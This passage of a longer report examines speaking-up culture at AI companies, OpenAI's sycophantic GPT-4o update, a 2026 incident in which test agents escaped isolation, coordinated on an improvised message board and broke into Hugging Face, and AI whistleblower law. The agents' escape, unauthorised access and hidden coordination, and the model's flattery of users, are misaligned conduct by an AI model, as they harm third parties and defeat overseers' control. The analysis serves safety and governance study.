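Loyalty to a mission could silence people who aren't afraid. An employee who believes her company is the most careful AI developer may worry that criticising it will help a more reckless rival. Turner and Pratkanis's account of groupthink, in which members protect the group's good name, makes this plausible. But commitment can also make people speak up. Ayesha, one of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed, often felt she had to object when she thought "something terrible was happening" on her team or in her company. She thought the people most invested in the work had often faced discrimination themselves.

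Those people may also face the greatest risks. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to be the one to find a serious problem near a launch, and he saw no protections for whistleblowers.

As with Starliner, protecting people may not help if they expect to be ignored. Suppose an engineer values stopping a bad launch at 100 and rates the personal harm from objecting at 5. Objecting makes sense only if she thinks it has more than a 5% chance of succeeding. A credible promise of no retaliation might reduce the harm to 2 and the threshold to 2%, but she will still say nothing if she thinks her chance is 1%. To raise that estimate, she needs evidence that managers have changed their minds before. Ali and colleagues cite a study in which 80% of algorithm auditors said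 they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

### Why better teams can report more errors

If a company persuades people to speak up, its records may make it look less safe. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, found this problem in hospitals and described it in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996).

Edmondson surveyed staff in eight hospital units and compared their answers with the rate of medication errors investigators had detected in each. She expected well-led teams whose members worked well together to make fewer errors, but those teams had higher detected error rates.

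Perhaps good teams were more willing to talk about their mistakes. To check, Edmondson sent a research assistant, who didn't know the units' error rates or survey scores, to observe them and interview staff. The assistant found that the units differed widely in how openly people discussed mistakes, and the more open units generally had more detected errors. In units where staff feared blame, mistakes were more likely to stay hidden.

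Eight units are too few to be conclusive, and nobody knew how many errors each unit had actually made, so the open units might have made more errors as well as reported more. But the study shows why a low count can be misleading when people have a reason to hide what they are counting.

An AI company faces the same difficulty. Suppose its products have 100 serious problems in a year and staff report 20 of them. The next year, staff file 60 reports. They may have become more open and reported 60% of the same number of problems, or they may still be reporting only 20% while the number of problems has risen to 300. The count alone can't distinguish a welcome increase in openness from an alarming increase in problems.

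An independent search can help estimate how many problems go unreported. Suppose an outside auditor finds 40 problems in the second year, and staff had already reported 24 of them. This suggests that staff report about 60% of problems, so their 60 reports imply about 100 problems in total. If staff had reported only eight of the 40, the reporting rate would be about 20% and the total about 300. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

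The estimate assumes that the auditor and the staff search independently. But both will find obvious faults more easily than obscure ones, so the overlap will probably make staff seem more forthcoming than they are. The auditor needs to look for problems with plans as well as products, or the estimate will leave out the objections that are hardest to raise.

Setting managers a target for the number of reports would make the count less useful, because they could lower it by discouraging people from reporting or raise it by asking for trivial complaints. It would be better to record whether each person who objected got an answer, what reasons the answer gave and whether the decision changed. Even then, a high success rate might mean only that people raise easy objections and withhold difficult ones.

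### Can a team feel too safe?

Companies can also ask staff directly whether they feel able to speak. Edmondson did this in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Her questions included whether teammates would hold a mistake against someone and whether members could bring up difficult problems. Teams that felt safer did more to learn from their work, such as seeking feedback and discussing errors, and they tended to perform better.

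Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from cohesion. Her results fit the idea that safety helps teams learn and that learning helps them perform. But she didn't assign teams different levels of safety, and success may make people feel safer.

Surveys of this kind also depend on honest answers. Someone who is afraid to object in a meeting may be afraid to admit it on a company questionnaire, particularly in a small team, so the most intimidating manager could get a good score. Having an outside body collect the answers and withhold results for very small groups from the company would reduce this problem, but it would also make a single bad team harder to find.

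More psychological safety may not always improve performance. In *The Limits of Psychological Safety* (2023), Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli found that performance in routine work declined when psychological safety rose from moderate to very high levels. In such work, doing a familiar task reliably matters more than trying something new. Strong collective accountability, in which team members answer together for the results, reduced this decline.

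Edmondson answers such criticism by saying that psychological safety doesn't mean comfort or low standards. She and Michaela Kerrissey argued in *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety* (2025) that a team can be both candid and demanding. The finding about accountability supports her, since safety did less damage where people still had to answer for their work. But it also means a company can't assume that making people feel safe will produce high standards.

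Testing an AI model involves both routine work and judgment. If a team runs the same 500 checks before every release, an engineer who feels free to skip the dull ones could miss a serious fault. But the team also needs people who will question whether those are the right checks. A manager can require an engineer to finish every check and still thank her for saying that half of them are useless.

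## Two OpenAI failures that staff had partly noticed

Twice in 15 months, OpenAI staff saw signs of a problem before it affected anyone outside the company, but OpenAI carried on. In the first case, the decision-makers knew about the doubts. In the second, several teams each had part of the evidence.

### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release the next day, a Friday, and by Sunday had decided something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

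OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how engineers combined several changes that each looked useful alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

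Before the launch, automated tests measured skills such as maths and coding, and safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user could do. Experienced model designers also talked to the model in what staff call "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the update. But some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more worried about tone and style, and they hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but OpenAI's launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy.

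OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update because users had liked the model, and later described this as "the wrong call". A promise not to punish objections would probably have made no difference, because the testers had already spoken up and the people deciding had heard them but launched anyway.

The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. The AI newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, and notes that odd models are common and can be hard to diagnose. If testers feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be fine, a company that stopped every time would release very little.

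Even so, the good scores should have been less reassuring. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault in its behaviour, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of faulty updates and 30% of sound ones. Their unease raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.27), or 23%. If no automated test measures that kind of fault, a faulty update is as likely to pass as a sound one, so the probability stays at 23% however many tests the update passes.

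The user test may even have been misleading, since people can enjoy a model that flatters them.

When there is a 23% chance of a fault, delaying a launch for more testing is worthwhile if the testing would reveal the fault and a bad launch would do more than about four times as much harm as the delay. That chance alone doesn't mean the company should cancel the launch. OpenAI could have used a delay to collect the conversations that bothered its testers and look for what they had in common.

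After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement even when user tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

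Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI has kept the most important of these promises. The best evidence would be a launch delayed because testers were uneasy about a model that scored well, but such a delay could easily go unreported. A new sycophancy test is easier to confirm, but it covers only a fault that OpenAI already knows about. The company could settle this by publishing how often testers objected to a launch and what it did each time.

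### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the weeks before, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report released the same day.

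| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
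| 4–5 July | An internal service failed, and responders found an unauthorised account on it | Staff blocked known weaknesses and rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't detect the break-in |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data were affected |
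| 19–20 July | Another security alert led OpenAI to investigate | Staff stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face |

On 17 July OpenAI still thought it might be a victim. It publicly disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, about eight weeks after the first observation.

OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and passed them on. It says the agents' behaviour didn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it could require several specialist teams. On 5 July, responders treated the outage as a security problem. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, but the leaders in charge didn't understand the significance of the agents' communication. The repairs blocked the routes the agents were known to use but didn't address their tendency to look for new ones.

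The situation resembled a hidden profile, since each team had only part of the evidence. Suppose the chance of a serious loss of control is 1%, and each of three warnings is four times as likely to appear during such a loss as otherwise. A team that sees one warning should put the probability at about 4%, and might reasonably carry on. Someone who sees all three should put it at about 39% if the warnings are independent. The actual warnings probably weren't fully independent, so the figure would be lower, but each team could still have acted sensibly while the company missed the danger.

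That explanation doesn't fully account for what happened on 27 June. Responders had already connected the alert, the hacking test and the message board when on-call staff advised against stopping. OpenAI doesn't say why they gave that advice. They may have been used to odd behaviour, since OpenAI calls cheating by models a common problem. If so, this could be an example of what Diane Vaughan, writing about NASA, called the normalisation of deviance. A hacking test is also supposed to produce alarming activity, so staff could have assumed that what they saw was expected.

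OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used the software on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved the software using what it learned from the incident.

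The two accounts differ slightly on how much blame OpenAI accepts. In its summary, the company writes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report, it writes only that they "could have" done so.

OpenAI is now writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe automated alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before the Challenger launch. The plan also covers misbehaviour that employees spot, but the 30-minute deadline applies to automated alerts.

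A year before the incident, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveyed AI companies about safety, that it had incident-response programmes and aimed to respond "in a rapid, coordinated way". The new rules are more specific, but their value depends on whether somebody uses them to stop an important test.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the incident: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine researchers there, and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' activity and a large archive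 of the agents' messages.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the observation in late May and the discovery in mid-July. The researchers' seven questions were all about the agents and the test. The company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. The alert on 27 June and the outage on 5 July fell within the dates, but the researchers weren't asked to find out why staff had responded as they did.

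The researchers couldn't question the main model involved, although OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues were allowed to say whether the company had removed anything important, and they reported no important removals beyond those marked in the text.

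The volume of material was another limit. The three could not have covered it in six days without AI, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the intrusion, to analyse the records. They found mistakes in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". This criticism is fair, though OpenAI became more generous as the work went on. The original plan was for two days, and the outside researchers got a much fuller set of records on their last visit.

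Because of the narrow scope, the public has only OpenAI's account of how its staff handled the warnings. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) criticises this account for lacking self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture. After the Challenger disaster, the Rogers Commission took testimony from the engineers who had objected and the managers who had overruled them. A comparable inquiry at OpenAI would ask the team that noticed the activity in May how worried it was, whom it told and what answer it got.

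### Groupthink, divided responsibility, speed or metrics?

There is little evidence of groupthink in either case. The GPT-4o testers voiced their unease, and OpenAI considered it before the launch. In the Hugging Face case, nobody has described doubters keeping quiet in a meeting to preserve agreement. People might still have held back without OpenAI mentioning it, or even knowing.

Divided responsibility explains the second failure better. Different people saw different signals, and the leaders handling the July outage lacked information that others in the company had. This explanation is also convenient for OpenAI, because it attributes the failure to the organisation's structure rather than to anyone's judgement. If the on-call staff on 27 June had the authority to stop the test and chose not to, the company needs to examine that decision as well as its reporting lines.

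The evidence that speed contributed to these failures is mostly circumstantial. GPT-4o had received five major updates in less than a year, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after opening the July security incident. A slower pace would have given the testers time to work out what felt wrong, and the July responders time to find the earlier reports. But OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline in its account of the GPT-4o launch, and there is no direct evidence that anyone ignored the July warnings to save time.

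OpenAI blames the GPT-4o failure largely on giving metrics more weight than judgement. The metrics measured whether people liked the model, while testers had sensed something the metrics didn't capture. The Hugging Face case suggests the opposite risk, because staff judged that a test could continue while software that might have caught the danger wasn't running. A company that learned only from the GPT-4o failure might trust experts' instincts too much.

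In both cases, staff needed strong evidence before their doubts could stop anything. The GPT-4o testers' impression conflicted with good scores, and the June responders' alert could have been part of a normal test. A less drastic response, such as a short pause while someone from another team looked at the evidence, would have let OpenAI take both warnings seriously before knowing whether they were right.

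### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson says he led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches. He resigned after three and a half years and argued in The Atlantic in October 2026 that the company's "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) describes the essay secondhand, from a TechCrunch article. TechCrunch reported no connection between his departure and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

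Robinson's main criticism is that OpenAI relies on trial and error, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. He argues that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as AI systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down.

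The two failures illustrate his point. Trial and error limited the damage from the GPT-4o update because OpenAI could restore the old version within days, but OpenAI couldn't undo a break-in at another company. Hiring people from safety-critical industries doesn't guarantee safety either, since NASA had many such people and still lost the space shuttle Columbia.

Robinson also considered whether he should have stayed and fought for changes. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to think about big changes, let alone make them. Employees who don't fear retaliation may still not challenge a plan if they spend all their time carrying it out. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside the company.

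His job gave him a good view of how OpenAI prepared its launches, but it isn't clear how much he saw of the internal tests behind the July incident. He is also only one former employee. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but insisted that the decision to speak out was his alone.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He added that it was strengthening its security and monitoring and expanding its work with outside evaluators. OpenAI did pause some training after the Hugging Face incident, and in late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, was still on hold. The pause was costly, but it came after a failure, whereas Robinson was criticising how the company works before failures happen.

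### Evaluators with an employee's access

On 12 September 2026, after a similar pledge by Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for evaluators to work inside a company: outsiders had usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the trouble began much earlier in development.

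OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments cover less than an ordinary employee's access would allow.

| Evaluator | What it will study | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
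| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, and a public report |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organisation's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

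These limits matter because the July failure was partly a failure to connect what different employees knew. An evaluator who could read internal messages might have found the May observation, but one who saw only selected tests and records might not have. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which makes the team a poor channel for someone who wants to share a worry without the company knowing.

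OpenAI also keeps some control over what the evaluators publish. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although such a model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

The agreements do contain some protections. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and its complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also refer access disputes to that committee, so an executive's refusal of a request may not be final.

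Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He is right on the published terms. OpenAI could still keep the promise, since it calls this a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027. A useful test will be whether evaluators can then talk to any employee who wants to speak with them.

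## Confidentiality agreements and the laws that protect AI whistleblowers

David Robinson criticised OpenAI in a national magazine when he left the company in 2026. Until May 2024, a former employee who publicly criticised the company could lose shares they had already earned.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused, or who signed and later broke the promise, risked losing their vested equity, which they already owned. Those who signed also couldn't reveal that the agreement existed.

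Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign the company's non-disparagement terms, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He wanted to be free to warn the public about the technology he had helped build. After the press reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he hadn't known about the equity terms and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

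The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. An employee deciding whether to sign could judge it only by the written terms, and former colleagues who had signed couldn't discuss their agreements.

Non-disparagement terms go further than ordinary confidentiality terms. A company has good reason to stop former staff from publishing a model's design or a way around its safeguards. But a former employee who had promised never to criticise OpenAI would break that promise by arguing that its published safety tests are too weak, even though she would reveal no secret.

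These promises also make silence hard to interpret. Suppose 30 researchers leave a company in a year, ten have serious worries, and five of those would speak publicly if free to. If an agreement silences four of the five, outsiders hear one warning, which they can easily dismiss as a personal grievance. Janis described the same misreading of silence in meetings, where members count quiet colleagues as supporters.

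### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, and two from DeepMind. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports that the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, and that about half the signatories withheld their names. All the signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous.

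They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
- Give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Support "a culture of open criticism", in which staff can also take concerns to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
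- Don't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had largely met the first request a few weeks earlier by changing its exit terms. It responded to the letter by telling Axios that rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included board members. It later published its policy on raising concerns. A company hotline meets only part of the second request, because it doesn't connect staff with regulators or an independent organisation.

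The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept because an employee would decide for herself when the other processes had failed, and she might publish something that helps an attacker. But if she can never go public, the company can keep a warning from getting out by not answering it. Requiring her to try an independent body first, as the second request would allow, seems a fair way to reduce both risks.

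### Google DeepMind's contracts

In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some DeepMind employees in London had contracts that forbade them to criticise Google even after leaving. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), the evidence was one employment contract and interviews with two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. The dispute had gained momentum after Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind research engineer, told the BBC she opposed Google's military work.

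Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, adds that dozens of employees discussed the clause internally, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee told the Post that the public often has no other way to learn about the harm AI might do.

Google replied that it doesn't enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed its terms for new hires. A spokesperson said the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. But Google hasn't removed the clause from existing contracts, so longer-serving researchers, who may know the most, have the strictest terms.

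One employee argued that if Google can't enforce the clause, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". There may be a more mundane explanation, since companies often leave old clauses in place out of habit. But if Google never intends to use the clause, it would lose little by deleting it. A signed amendment would also protect staff better than a spokesperson's assurance, which a later executive could withdraw.

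British law already gives these employees some protection. The Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include a report that someone's health or safety is in danger. But the Act sets extra conditions for disclosures to the press. A DeepMind researcher could therefore report a danger to a regulator fairly safely but still be unsure whether she could write a critical article about it.

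### Dangers that break no law

In most of the United States, the law protects AI workers less. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, such as a factory dumping poison in a river, but the Right to Warn signatories pointed out that many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal yet. An engineer who thinks her company is about to release a dangerous model may not be able to name a law it is breaking.

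No single federal law protects all whistleblowers. Government employees can report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but the laws for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Sayidali and colleagues write that most state laws protect only reports of law-breaking, though New York is an exception. California's general law also protects only reports of law-breaking, and it leaves out contractors, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Leaving out contractors is a serious gap because AI companies often hire them as red teamers.

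Sayidali and colleagues apply this to the Hugging Face intrusion. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might escape its test environment and told the government. To report the risk safely, she might first have needed a lawyer to find a law the company was about to break.

Tying protection to law-breaking helps courts, which can usually decide whether a statute forbids something more easily than whether a danger is substantial. It also helps employers, who want to know in advance which reports the law protects. But American courts have applied the substantial-danger standard to government employees for decades, so they wouldn't have to invent a standard for AI.

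### What California's SB 53 protects

California passed SB 53 partly to address this gap. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a general AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

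California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives special protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include an injury caused by losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Someone who tests models for these dangers should qualify, but an engineer in advertising who happens to see the test results probably wouldn't.

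A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

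A covered employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list of recipients doesn't include newspapers or independent researchers.

| Who reports what | SB 53's special protection | California's general law |
|---|---|---|
| A safety tester tells the Attorney General that a model could help terrorists kill hundreds of people | Yes | Only if she reasonably believes the company is breaking the law |
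| An advertising engineer makes the same report | No | Only if he reasonably believes the company is breaking the law |
| A contractor who red-teams the model makes the same report | No | No |
| The safety tester tells a newspaper instead | No | No |
| An employee tells the Attorney General that a large developer is ignoring its published safety framework | Only if the job is covered | Yes |

The last row makes the law broader than it first appears. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that ignores its own framework breaks state law. Any employee, whatever their job, can then report it under California's general law. The same applies to materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company could reduce this exposure by promising less in its framework, but the public would be able to see that.

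The catastrophe threshold is harder to get around. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the incident didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Whistleblowers fall under different rules and can warn of harm that hasn't happened yet, but an employee who foresaw a limited break-in would still have had to argue that it could plausibly escalate to a billion dollars in damage. Critics have likewise objected that the law leaves out smaller-scale risks (Booth, 2025).

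### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must also let covered employees report these dangers and violations internally and anonymously. The employee needs only a good-faith belief, which is a lower standard. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report.

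Anonymity has limits in a specialised team. If only four people know about a test result, a manager can guess who reported it. In the Korean experiment with a language model, hiding a junior's identity also made it easier for seniors to ignore the opinion. The monthly updates may help more, because they let the employee find out whether anyone is considering the report.

If the company punishes a covered employee, SB 53 makes it easier for her to win in court. She must first show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway. A judge who was 60% sure that the company would have fired her regardless of the report would accept this defence under the usual civil standard, which requires only more than 50%, but probably not under SB 53.

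A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. When deciding whether to grant relief, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, since a victory years later may come too late to reassure them.

It is less clear how much money an employee could recover. SB 53 lets a court award legal fees and preserves remedies under other laws, but it doesn't set out damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) reads the law as allowing damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts expensive lawsuits over what relief is available. That uncertainty alone could give someone with as much equity at stake as Kokotajlo a reason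 to keep quiet.

### The late amendments

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected more people. The July version still covered contractors (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The legislature rewrote the bill on 5 September, near the end of the session, removing contractors and cutting the maximum penalty for breaking the transparency rules from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis by the same committee. Early drafts had also covered board members and officers (Winshell, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, 2025).

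It isn't clear who asked for the narrower protections, though lobbying is a likely explanation. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed the bill, and other business groups said they would oppose it unless lawmakers amended it. Senator Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details of the late changes, and a spokesperson declined to say who had been involved. The newspaper obtained letters in which opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower protections.

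Excluding contractors from protection probably did the most damage. Red teamers on short contracts may see a dangerous result before anyone else, and a company can get rid of them by not renewing their contracts. Restricting protection to certain jobs also means that employees must work out whether their job legally qualifies before they speak, which does little to encourage people who are already nervous.

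Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic supported it. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* presents the whistleblower protections as part of a system in which companies also publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Encode AI (2025) praised this "trust-but-verify" approach in July, before the late amendments.

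*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that because AI changes so quickly, lawmakers risk locking in bad rules or acting too late, so the law should first produce evidence about the dangers. Companies have most of the expertise and describe their own precautions, while the government checks their claims. Employees matter to such a system because they can tell the government when a company's account is false. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

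The sponsors can reasonably say that a narrow law was better than none, since Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. But according to Pho, Wiener has since said that the state should have gone with the original draft.

Another critic thinks SB 53 goes too far. *More on SB 53* argues that California already had significant protections for whistleblowers and that the new ones have serious side-effects. One plausible side-effect is that a manager might hesitate to dismiss a poor performer who has filed a report, because the company would have to meet the higher standard of proof. That is a real drawback, but it should be modest when the law covers only a small group of specialists.

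### The federal bill

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would protect AI workers across the United States. The Senate referred it to a committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regularly passes. A House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has its own whistleblower provisions. In August 2026 all three were still proposals.

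Grassley's bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, without a threshold of 50 casualties. It would cover contractors and former employees, and let them report to Congress as well as to managers and regulators. A whistleblower who wins a case could get their job back, twice their lost pay, and compensation. Companies couldn't make employees sign away these rights or force disputes into private arbitration.

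In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but identify several gaps. The most troubling is a phrase that protects employees who report a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, but not those who report the danger itself. An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. The company could cite almost any response, such as one extra meeting, to argue that the law did not protect her.

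The bill also does not protect staff at many outside evaluators, because they work for neither the AI company nor one of its paid contractors. This gap became more important when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let evaluators work inside the companies. Gitau and colleagues propose extending protection to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

They also want the bill to cover the loss of unvested equity and retaliation involving someone's visa, two threats that matter particularly to AI workers. They propose fining companies up to 1% of their worldwide revenue for retaliation, which would be at most $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion.

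The definitions in a whistleblower law can decide most cases brought under it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at public companies. By 2010 the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the act, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress then changed the law to cover subsidiaries. A vague definition in an AI law could also leave the first whistleblowers unprotected.

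### Protection in the European Union

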